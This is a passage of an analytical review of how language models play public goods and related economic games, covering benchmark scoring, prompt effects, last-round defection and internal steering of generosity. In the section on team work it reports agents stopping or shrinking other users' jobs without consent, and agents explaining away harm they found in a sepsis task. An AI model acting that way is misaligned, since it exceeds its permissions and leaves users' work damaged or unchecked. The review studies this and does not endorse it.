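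The 85-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models is four times the 21-point shift from the table persona, so the 4B model would probably contribute more than the 32B model however a researcher laid out the prompt. Changes of content can have a larger effect than layout. The goal, the request for reasoning and the other differences between studies shifted GPT-4o's contributions by 76 points, nearly as much as the gap between the Qwen3 models.

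A ranking of models by contribution would be more trustworthy if researchers ran each model on many wordings of the same game and based the margin of error on the spread across wordings rather than across repeated runs. Two models would then count as different only if one gave more than the other under nearly all the wordings. By that standard, the evidence for ranking the Qwen2.5 models is weak.

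## Whether a contribution shows strategic skill

Some researchers treat a contribution as a measure of ability instead of generosity. They disagree about whether giving nothing or giving everything shows ability, because giving nothing is the dominant strategy but giving everything makes the whole group richer. Strategic skill means working out which choice best serves a given goal, taking into account what others will do, so whether a contribution shows skill depends on what the model was trying to achieve.

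### The argument from low contributions

The case for reading low contributions as skill rests on three premises:

1. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.
2. The model is trying to earn as much as it can for itself.
3. The model gives little because it has worked out that giving little pays best.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, score the game on this reasoning. In their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, ten copies of a model play 20 rounds with an MPCR of 0.2, and each copy receives 20 tokens per round. The score is 100 × (20 − average contribution) / 20, so a model that never contributes scores 100 and one that always contributes everything scores 0. When the MPCR is above 1, the scoring is reversed.

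The premise about goals is safer here than in most studies, because Huang and colleagues tell each model to maximise its total tokens by the end of the game. But the score can rank groups in the opposite order from their token totals. If each copy receives 20 new tokens a round, ten copies that never contribute finish with 400 tokens each and score 100, while ten that always contribute everything finish with 800 each and score 0.

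Giving nothing pays best in any single round, but not necessarily over a repeated game in which other players react. Take four players with 20 tokens a round and an MPCR of 0.4. Suppose that three of them contribute everything until somebody fails to, and then stop for good. The fourth player's earnings over ten rounds depend on its strategy:

| Fourth player's strategy | Total earnings |
|---|---|
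| Never contribute | 44 + 9 × 20 = 224 |
| Always contribute everything | 10 × 32 = 320 |
| Contribute everything for nine rounds, then nothing | 9 × 32 + 44 = 332 |

A purely selfish player who understood these partners would give 90% of its endowment, which would score 10 out of 100 under the GAMA-Bench formula. Never contributing is better only against partners who would not reciprocate.

The hardest premise to check is that models contribute little because they have worked out the payoffs. GAMA-Bench includes a second free-riding game, the diner's dilemma, in which ten people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish costs 20 and is worth 20 to the diner, while the cheap one costs 10 and is worth 15. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 1 to their share of the bill, so it is the dominant strategy, and GAMA-Bench gives a score of 100 for always ordering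 it. A model that is good at finding dominant strategies should score well in both games.

| Model | Public goods score | Diner's dilemma score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.0 | 14.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 27.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Larger Llama models free-ride more in the public goods game and less in the restaurant game. Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's results to a conservative style of play that avoids spending. That style would explain both results for the larger models, since keeping tokens and ordering the cheap dish both limit spending. The prompts may also contribute. The goal in the restaurant prompt is to balance the quality of the dish against the shared cost, which is vaguer than maximising tokens.

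The public goods score also changes for reasons unrelated to ability. Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 at a sampling temperature of 0 and 93.4 at a temperature of 1, although each score comes from a single run.

### The argument from high contributions

Reading high contributions as skill requires a different set of premises:

1. The group earns most when everybody contributes everything.
2. A model's own contribution leads others to contribute.
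3. The model contributes because it has worked this out.

The claim about the group follows from arithmetic whenever the MPCR is above 1/*n*. The claim about influence holds only in some games. Partners can reciprocate in repeated play, and copies of one model may all choose alike, but a contribution in a one-shot game with strangers cannot influence anyone. GPT-4o's 96% contribution rate in Li and Shirado's one-shot game therefore can't have been a sound way to build a reputation.

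There is little evidence that models contribute because they see the joint gain. Llama-3.3-70B justified its full contributions partly by a mistake about its own payoff. In another GAMA-Bench test, Huang and colleagues put nine copies of GPT-3.5 in a group with a scripted player that never contributed. The copies raised their contributions over the rounds, which rewarded the free-rider. A player trying to encourage reciprocation would have lowered its contributions.

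Contributing everything is the dominant strategy for a model whose goal is to maximise the group's total. At an MPCR of 0.4 with four players, each token it contributes becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, whatever the others do. The model therefore does not need to influence the other players.

### Skill at what?

Each argument holds if the player has the goal it assumes, but many prompts don't specify a goal. In that four-player game, two players who both calculate perfectly can contribute very different amounts. A player that values other people's tokens at 0.4 times its own should give nothing, while one that values them at 0.6 times its own should give all 20 tokens.

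The effect of stating a goal is visible in a related game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had six copies of a model play a collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability the researchers set.

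An equal share of the target is 20 units. When the risk is zero, there is nothing to prevent and the pool pays nothing back, so a contribution only wastes the player's money, and neither kindness nor caution can explain it. The table gives the average total each player paid, first under a neutral prompt with no goal, then under the same prompt with an added statement that only the player's own cash mattered.

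| Model | Risk 0%, no goal | Risk 0%, own-cash goal | Risk 10%, own-cash goal | Risk 90%, own-cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal nearly eliminated wasted payments by Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced those by Qwen. These models could identify pointless payments, so their payments under the prompt without a goal did not show a lack of skill.

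However, the goal did not make most models weigh the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its share at high risk. At a 10% risk, a player who saves everything in a group that pays nothing expects to keep 36 of its 40 units, compared with 20 if everyone pays an equal share. An extremely cautious player might pay 20 units at both low and high risk, so the results at zero risk are easier to interpret than those at 10%.

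Huynh and colleagues also paused games played under the original prompt and asked one player which strategy had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they contributed almost the same amounts at low and high risk. A model can therefore know which strategy pays more without using that knowledge when it plays, and this would not be visible from its contributions alone.

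### Kindness and confusion in people

Economists faced the same problem with human players. James Andreoni's 1995 paper *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* removed the motive for kindness by paying players according to their earnings rank within the group. Contributing then helped rivals and could not increase the total prize money, so only players who misunderstood the incentives would contribute. Comparing this version with the ordinary game, Andreoni concluded that about 75% of participants were cooperative and that about half of those were confused. One weakness of the method is that ranking may make people more competitive as well as removing their reason to be kind.

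In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had each participant play with three computer players. Participants knew this, so they had no reason to contribute out of kindness. They still contributed about half as much as people did in groups of humans, which suggests that confusion accounts for roughly half of ordinary contributions.

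*Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2013), by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, compared the ordinary game with a version in which participants did not know they were playing with other people. They put coins into a "black box" that returned money according to an unexplained formula, and contributed about as much as people in the ordinary game. Showing players more clearly how their contributions benefited others reduced giving, and when contributing everything paid best, people still held some money back. Similar averages can have different causes, though, since somebody facing a black box may put money in just to find out what it does.

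Confusion may account for half of what people contribute, and a model that contributes about as much as people do has matched that combined amount. Researchers can also borrow a useful method from the human experiments by removing one possible motive and seeing whether the contribution changes.

### Five explanations for giving half

A contribution of half the endowment is the hardest to interpret. It is not the best choice for a player who cares only about its own tokens. A player who also places a fixed value on each token other players receive should give everything or nothing, unless giving and keeping a token are worth exactly the same to it. There are at least five other possible explanations, and each could be tested in a different way.

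| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: the model splits the money evenly between itself and the group | Tell it that the other players are programs whose earnings go to nobody | The contribution drops |
| A round-number or midpoint default | Give it 37 tokens and let it contribute at most 14 | It gives 10, or 7, the middle of the range |
| Recall of published experiments | Keep the familiar description but change the payoffs so that giving half makes no sense | It still gives about half |
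| Confusion about the rules | Ask control questions, and set the return to zero | It answers wrongly, or gives tokens that benefit nobody |
| Conditional cooperation | State that the others give 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 on average | Its contribution rises with theirs |

The test with 37 tokens also helps to identify fairness, since a model aiming for an even split would give 18 or 19 if allowed, and so should give the maximum of 14. Each test needs to change only one thing, because two explanations can be true at once. For example, a model might recall that people give about half and also expect its partners to do so.

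Self-play is a poor test of conditional cooperation. Qwen3-14B's constant contribution of 10 points in Bin Tareaf's experiment could come from a fixed habit or from a group of conditional cooperators who all start at 10 and match one another. Only partners that give something other than 10 could distinguish the two.

Bin Tareaf tested whether models were relying on recall by changing the payoffs of familiar games. In one version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received a guaranteed 40 points. The right response is to reject anything below 40, whereas people in the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, so it applied the human threshold from the ordinary game. Of the twelve models, only the distilled 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 had the correct threshold.

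### Raising the return above one

The simplest test for the public goods game is to change the MPCR so that the best choice also changes. Suppose a model in a group of four contributes 10 of its 20 tokens both at an MPCR of 0.4 and at an MPCR of 1.2. At 0.4, the model loses 0.6 for each token it contributes. At 1.2, it gains 0.2 for each token, so contributing everything is the dominant strategy.

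By keeping 10 tokens at the higher return, the model reduces its own earnings by 2 tokens and those of each of the other three players by 12. A selfish player and a generous player would both contribute all 20. A player who only wanted to finish ahead of the others would contribute nothing, because each token contributed raises everyone else's earnings by 1.2 and its own by 0.2. None of these goals leads to giving 10 at both returns. The model is not responding to the payoffs, so its contribution of 10 tokens at an MPCR of 0.4 does not show that it is fair, cautious or strategic.

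A model that values the group's total should give 20 at both returns, so giving the same amount at both does not always show a lack of strategic skill. A third setting with an MPCR below 1/*n*, such as 0.1, identifies a model that gives from habit, because contributing then reduces the group's total.

| Type of player | MPCR 0.1 | MPCR 0.4 | MPCR 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, understands the payoffs | 0 | 0 | 20 |
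| Maximises the group's total | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wants to finish ahead of the others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives half from habit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives everything from habit | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In GAMA-Bench, Huang and colleagues cover part of this range by setting the multiplier to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for groups of ten, which gives MPCRs from 0 to 0.4. Based on the benchmark's scores, GPT-3.5 contributed about 58%, 71%, 48%, 59% and 74% of its tokens at these settings. At a multiplier of 0, every contributed token is lost, so contributing 58% is strong evidence of confusion. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the model did not understand the rules.

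Gemini 1.5 Pro contributed nothing at any of the five multipliers and scored 100 each time. But zero is the dominant strategy at all of them, so a model that always answers "0" would get the same score as one that works out the payoffs. With ten players, the dominant strategy changes only when the multiplier is above 10. The scoring formula allows for that case, but the published tests do not include it. GPT-4o scored lower than Gemini even though it responded more to the payoffs, contributing nothing at a multiplier of 0 and about 10% at 4.

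### Skill measured in another game

Another way to test either argument is to measure strategic skill in a game where generosity hardly matters, then compare the results with contributions. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a suitable game in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is safe. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and earn 39, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each step down takes one more step of reasoning, and people most often ask for 17.

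Bin Tareaf measured how far each model's requests were from the human distribution. The measure is the average distance one would have to shift the model's requests to match people's, divided by the width of the range, which is 9 points. In the Qwen3 family it fell steadily with size:

| Model | Distance from human play | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 5.2 |
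| Qwen3-14B | 0.218 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.062 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.166 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.224 | 2.0 |

People request about 17 points on average, so the 4B model's distance of 5.7 is possible only if it nearly always asked for about 11. That is a poor choice when a player can get 20 for certain. The 8B model did little better, and it also accepted all 540 offers in each version of the ultimatum game, including offers of 10 when rejecting them paid 40. These two Qwen3 models were the ones that gave their whole endowment in the public goods game, and their other results suggest that they did so more from confusion than from kindness.

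A model can choose much as people do without playing well. In this game's equilibrium, players choose at random, asking for 15 or 16 half the time and 17 a fifth of the time, and people ask for more than that on average. The measure also gives a strange ranking in the Qwen2.5 family, where the larger model, 14B, is further from people. Its distance of 0.224 is exactly what a program that always asked for 19 would get, so the model probably always asked for 19, which takes one step of reasoning.

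Contributions and distance from human play in the request game both fall with size in Qwen3 and rise with size in Qwen2.5, so the opposite trends in contributions may still reflect skill. Across the eleven models with complete data, the rank correlation between this distance and last-round contributions is about 0.8, so models that played the request game more like people tended to contribute less. This is some of the better evidence for reading low contributions as a sign of skill.

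The correlation depends heavily on three Qwen3 models at the extremes (4B, 8B and 32B). Without them, it drops to about 0.5 across the remaining eight models, which could easily be due to chance. The ability to reason in steps also doesn't make a model uncooperative in general, since Qwen3-32B was contributing nothing by the end of the public goods game but cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemma rounds.

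The separation is clearer in Affonso's data. Scores for strategic depth, from five games that reward step-by-step reasoning, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, a 48-fold difference, but that ratio exaggerates the contrast because the lowest cooperation rate is close to zero. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is a fairer comparison. It is 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation, so models still differ roughly five times as much in cooperation as in depth.

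One of the five games in the depth score is flawed. Affonso's version of the request game pays both players in full if their requests add up to 20 or less, but each must ask for at least 11, so this can never happen. The stated equilibrium of 15 is also wrong, since either player could do better by asking for 14. This makes the depth score less reliable, but one faulty game probably does not explain why the models agree so closely.

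Affonso also compared three pairs of models with and without trained reasoning, and the reasoning version scored higher on strategic depth in every pair. Cooperation barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% to 26.5%) and rose from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 (31.0% to 36.6%). If greater skill led directly to free-riding, cooperation should have fallen clearly in all three pairs.

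### Cooperating until the last round

The timing of cooperation can be better evidence of skill than its average level. In the worked example with partners who stop giving after a lapse, the best selfish strategy was to contribute for nine rounds and keep everything in the tenth. Several of Affonso's models, which were told the number of rounds, followed a similar pattern in results that combine all ten cooperation games.

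| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 games. Its average cooperation rate of 56.2%, close to GPT-4o Mini's 50.3%, does not show this sharp change. A selfish player who expected partners to reciprocate would also cooperate early and defect at the end, so Gemini's early cooperation is poor evidence of generosity but fairly good evidence of planning.

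Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of the final rounds, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Affonso suggests that its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but adds that the model may not apply backward induction to such choices. It would help to distinguish these explanations if the model were asked separately what a selfish player would do in round ten, as Huynh and colleagues did with payoffs.

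Defecting in the last round may also be a habit. In one of Bin Tareaf's variants of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives the highest payoff in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Two other models also defected in the last round, though they had nothing to gain. The models had probably learned that players defect in the last round, and did the same without calculating whether it would raise their payoff.

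Qwen3-235B showed the same habit in the collective-risk game. It typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. If the other five players pay their share in round ten, the sixth player's 2 units decide the outcome. When missing the target carries a 90% risk of losing the remaining money, paying leaves the player with 20 units for certain, while not paying leaves an average of 2.2. Huynh and colleagues found that the model skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it did not.

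### Fixed levels and fixed contributions

A strategic player should also learn from the other players during a game, but Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models don't. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level below. Teo proposes that training associates each type of game with a level, and that a model stays at that level however the game develops.

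Teo tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, in base and fine-tuned versions, on a public goods game with four players, ten rounds and an MPCR of 0.4. Teo also varied the temperature, numerical precision and wording, giving 360 combinations in total. Model size had no significant effect on the first-round contribution. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

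Larger models' contributions depended more on what they believed others would give. Teo told the models the others' average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, and recorded how much they gave, much as Fischbacher and colleagues had done with students. If others gave 10 tokens more, the 1.5B model gave 1.2 to 2.3 tokens more, the 7B model 2.5 to 3.4, and the 32B model 4.7 to 7.0. Human conditional cooperators give 5 to 7 more.

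Teo treats this as evidence that larger models reason more deeply, but the public goods game is badly suited to measuring levels of reasoning. A selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever it believes about the others, so level 1 and every level above it contribute the same amount. Matching the others' contributions shows conditional cooperation, or possibly a tendency to repeat a number from the prompt. Putting an irrelevant number in the prompt would show how much of the effect is repetition.

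Teo's other game, the beauty contest, measures levels of reasoning more directly. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks 50, a level-1 player about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Guesses generally fell with model size among four of the six models, but the 3B and 32B models did not fit the pattern. The 3B model guessed about 1 when heavily compressed and about 45 when less compressed, so its apparent level depended on numerical precision. Four models would follow a predicted order by chance about one time in 24, so the pattern is weak support for a link between model size and depth of reasoning.

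The results on how the game ends support Teo's claim better. The fine-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But at every temperature but one, it gave its usual amount in the round that the prompt identified as final. It responded to the general description of the game but not to which round it was playing. The newer commercial models in Affonso's study did react to the last round, so this may be a limitation of Qwen2.5 or of the model's size.

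Huynh and colleagues found a similar lack of adaptation in larger models when they gave each one five scripted partners. Because the scripts were fixed, the researchers could calculate the best possible play exactly. The models followed it in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best play was to contribute an equal share of 20 units, which most of the models tended to do anyway.

Two models also kept contributing after the pool had reached its target, when more units could not change the outcome. With partners who always contributed 4 units a round, Qwen3-235B wasted about 8 units per game this way and Grok 4.20 about 16. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of this may have been due to arithmetic errors. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna received the same information and nearly always stopped once the target was reached.

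### Strategies written as code

All these tests infer a strategy from choices. The programs that models wrote for Willis and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty because people can read them. Suppose a program contributes everything in the first round, then matches the others' average, and gives nothing in the last round. A reader can see, without running a game, that it reciprocates and that it exploits its partners at the end.

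Payoff responsiveness is also easy to test in a program. If the program's rule for choosing a contribution never uses the multiplier or the number of players, the contribution cannot depend on the MPCR. Researchers can run the same program at MPCRs of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2, against partners that give everything or nothing, with very little computation. A program with no random element needs only one run per situation, because it always gives the same answer.

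Willis and colleagues also set the goal for the models' strategies by telling them whether to put individual gain or collective benefit first. In their simulations, users tended to adopt the programs that had earned more, and populations, especially large ones, risked settling into outcomes that were bad for everybody. A program can be very good at earning points for its owner and still leave the group poorer.

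Writing a strategy is a different task from playing, however. A model that writes a careful program may still contribute half its endowment when asked for a number, just as the models in the collective-risk game answered questions about payoffs correctly but did not play accordingly. Giving the same model both tasks, with the same goal and partners, would show how often its choices match its program.

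## Whether contributions predict behaviour outside the game

A model's contribution might reflect a disposition that also shapes what it does elsewhere, or only how it responds to one kind of prompt. Researchers who give human questionnaires to language models face the same question, and their results are mixed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not reflect how they behaved on related tasks. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' self-reports predict their behaviour on honesty but not on sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

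If contributions reflect a lasting disposition, they should predict how a model behaves in other work. Something inside the model should also drive its giving in more than one game, and its generosity should persist when its partners change. Researchers have tested each of these predictions, but never all three on the same models.

### Six games and a science project

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight models of 0.6B to 70B play six economic games, then put the same models to work in teams. In the games, ten copies of a model form two groups of five and play five rounds, and the researchers ran each game 50 times per model. Their public goods game has two pools. Each player divides 10 tokens among three options:

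| Where the token goes | What the player gets back | What all ten players get in total |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 1 |
| Own group's pool (doubled, split five ways) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Global pool (multiplied by 1.5, split ten ways) | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Keeping everything is the dominant strategy, but the players earn the most in total if they all give everything to their group pools. Kumar and colleagues score each model by its average contribution to the group pool, so a model that gave all its tokens to the global pool would score zero. The published prompt gives the group size as eight, but ten players in two equal groups means five per group. A model that took the prompt literally would calculate a return of 0.25 instead of 0.4.

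Across all six games, larger models played slightly closer to the joint optimum, the outcome that is best for everyone. On a scale from 0 (the joint optimum) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), a tenfold increase in size was associated with a shift of 0.058 towards 0. Models trained to reason did not differ credibly from the others. In the public goods game, play came close to the joint optimum only 2.4% of the time.

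In the science project, four teams handle data, modelling, evaluation and writing. Each team has two or three copies of the model, and all four share a budget of between $0.50 and $10. They analyse an invented dataset, such as animal populations or industrial sensor readings, and write a report. Kumar and colleagues generated the data, so they know what a correct report should contain. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports on accuracy, quality and completeness, with scores expressed from 0 to 1.

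### How strong the link is

The table gives the estimated change in a report's score when a model is one standard deviation above average on a game measure, with the other measures held constant.

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game: tokens given to the group pool | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Team production game: units withdrawn | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
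| Shared resource: units taken | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| Shared resource with punishment: units taken | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

Models that gave more to the group pool wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and much less complete. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative models do better on all three outcomes, but the public goods results do not support this. Only the team production game gives figures with the same sign for all three outcomes. They are negative, and their meaning is unclear. A player loses one point for each unit withdrawn, which improves the team's output, and the players' combined payoff is highest when each withdraws about 6 units out of 10. A selfish player withdraws nothing. The negative figures could therefore mean that models which withdraw too much write worse reports, or that free-riders write better ones.

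More capable models might both play differently and write better reports, so Kumar and colleagues control for each model's size, whether it was trained to reason, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. The game measures were still associated with the reports after these controls. But the two shared-resource games are nearly the same, and their coefficients for quality are large and opposite in sign. This usually happens when two measures overlap too much for a regression to separate their effects, and it makes every other figure in the table harder to trust.

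The margins of error are probably also too narrow. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and condition, but each model has only one set of game scores, so the evidence about games comes from 41 models. The regression has no term for other similarities among a model's reports. If these similarities accounted for a fifth of the unexplained variation, the intervals should be about four times as wide, and all three public goods figures would be compatible with zero. Kumar and colleagues refit the regression in two stages so that the report scores could not influence the estimated game scores. The public goods figures kept their signs, at −0.05, +0.11 and −0.17, but this check does not account for the similarities among a model's reports.

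The grading adds some noise, since the judge's accuracy ratings differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale.

Kumar and colleagues call their result a predictive association and make no causal claim. They propose the games as a quick way to screen models, since running all six takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science project. To show that screening works, they would have to predict the reports of models left out of the regression.

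The project also lacks the central feature of a public goods game, because its agents share a budget and none has money of its own to keep. A model that free-rides in the game because it wants more tokens for itself has no reason to free-ride here.

### Other work in teams

A single score from a game could predict team behaviour in general only if models ranked similarly across team tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that the rankings changed between tasks. They asked single agents and teams of nine to build software under conflicting goals, such as catching nearly every case of sepsis while keeping treatment costs low. On the sepsis task, the team's safety score was about 59 points below the single agent's for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 1 point below for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models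 tested.

Much of the gap came from how agents divided responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, ran fewer checks on the finished system, and often ignored or explained away the harm they found. This resembles free-riding, because one agent has to make a check that benefits everyone. But an agent that stays within its assigned task is also following instructions, and the set-up doesn't reward it for doing less.

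*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to a conflict of interest by giving each agent its own user. In one environment, 4 to 16 agents run jobs for different researchers on a shared computing budget that is too small for all of them. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Selfishness is a poor explanation, because an idle agent fails its own user as well as the others. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about 4 to 7 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually ended with a better result for the group. Being considerate to individual partners was therefore different from achieving a good outcome for the group, and a contribution to a pool cannot distinguish the two.

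Paliskara and colleagues did not give their models a public goods game, so their results cannot show whether contributions would have predicted any of this. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) places a public goods problem inside a richer simulated world, where agents must clean a river for apples to grow. Agents running on frontier models cleaned actively at first, but fewer did so over successive trials. One wrote in its notes that it could rely on the others' cleaning and concentrate on harvesting.

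*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the clearest case of one model behaving in opposite ways. An agent can earn a reward on its own task, or give up that reward and spend points to uncover a hidden danger in another agent's task. In one version, scripted partners guarantee that the help leads to success. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping cost it more than it gained, although it answered questions about the payoffs perfectly. In another version, all the agents chose for themselves, and Fable's rate of helping fell from 56% when the check was free to 6% when it cost 0.15 points. Fable may be disposed to help only when it expects the help to be used, but its generosity in one version would still wrongly predict its generosity in the other.

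### Internal features behind giving

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the source of giving inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program trained to rewrite the numbers a layer of the model produces as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas.

The researchers had the model play the dictator game and changed one word of the prompt, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% of its money when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish. The researchers kept the 2,048 features most closely aligned with the difference between the two prompts, about one in 4,000, after checking that each pointed the same way in eight reworded pairs of prompts. Most of these features were in the middle layers.

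Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features cause giving by recording each feature's value under one prompt and inserting it while the model answered the other. This moved giving strongly in the expected direction. The 328 features that were more active on tasks needing several steps of reasoning had the largest effect. Replacing their values under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a random sample of 328 unclassified features from the 2,048.

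The researchers next combined the features into a single adjustment and added it to the model's internal numbers, with no persona in the prompt. They tested it in other games, including their one-shot public goods game. Adjusting towards generosity raised contributions there and adjusting towards selfishness lowered them, though the researchers plot these changes without reporting their size. In the trust game, where money sent to a partner triples and the partner may return some, the model sent 16.4% of its endowment without the adjustment, 43.2% when adjusted towards generosity and 2.8% when adjusted towards selfishness.

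Contributions in the public goods game and gifts in the dictator game therefore share some internal causes in this model, but it is less certain that those causes amount to generosity. The model gave 46.4% without any persona, so calling it "generous" changed little, and nearly all of the contrast came from the word "selfish". The features tend to promote either words such as "zero" and "minimal" or words such as "split" and "equal", so adjusting them may partly move the model between two stock answers, nothing and half.

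To test whether the adjustment affects numerical answers in general, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three short puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which is harder to shift than an open choice. A stricter check would be to have the model divide $100 between two accounts of its own. Wording can also produce internal signals. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that a model's late swing towards "Cooperate" vanished when the labels were neutral.

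Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built their adjustment from moral dilemmas rather than from a game. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 50 dilemmas, on subjects such as charity and helping colleagues, in altruistic and non-altruistic ways, and took the average difference in the model's internal activations between the two kinds of answer. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised its gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. This is some evidence that a model's answers to ordinary moral questions are connected to its choices in games.

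The connection was sometimes weak. In a game about making amends for a loss, the strongest push tripled a judge's rating of how altruistic the model sounded but raised the amount it offered by only 50%. Strong pushes in the selfish direction sometimes increased giving. Sun and Zhang did not test a public goods game.

Both experiments show that researchers can change how much a model gives by adjusting its internal features. Neither tested whether the same features account for ordinary differences in contributions between prompts or between models, and neither measured behaviour outside games. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the 41 models that Kumar and colleagues tested, so a researcher could apply the adjustment to it and see whether its teams' science reports change. This would be an experimental test, in one model, of the association they found across models.

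### Groups with fixed cooperators

Hu and colleagues placed copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 in groups of ten that included up to two fixed cooperators, the programs that always give everything. Contributions began at around 55% of a player's wealth and typically declined in groups without fixed cooperators. One fixed cooperator almost stopped the decline, and two reversed it.

Hu and colleagues argue that the models did not become more cooperative. With fixed cooperators present, the models underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 points more, and gave about 4 points less relative to what they expected the others to give. Hu and colleagues describe this as pessimism combined with strategic free-riding.

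A much simpler rule produces nearly the same numbers. Suppose every model gives 90% of what the other nine players gave on average in the last round, starting from 55%:

| Fixed cooperators | Contribution in round 10 under the rule | Average change per round under the rule | Change per round fitted by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | −3.7 points | −3.1 points |
| One | 51% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |
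| Two | 66% | +1.2 points | +1.2 points |

Players who follow this rule and expect the others to repeat their last average would also look pessimistic and stingy. In a group with two fixed cooperators, they would underestimate the others by about 5 points more than in a declining group, and fall short of their own expectations by about 3 points more. The 90% is only a convenient choice, and the three models did differ, with Gemini raising its contributions most readily. But the imperfect matching that Fischbacher and Gächter found in people is enough to produce the pattern, without any change in attitude.

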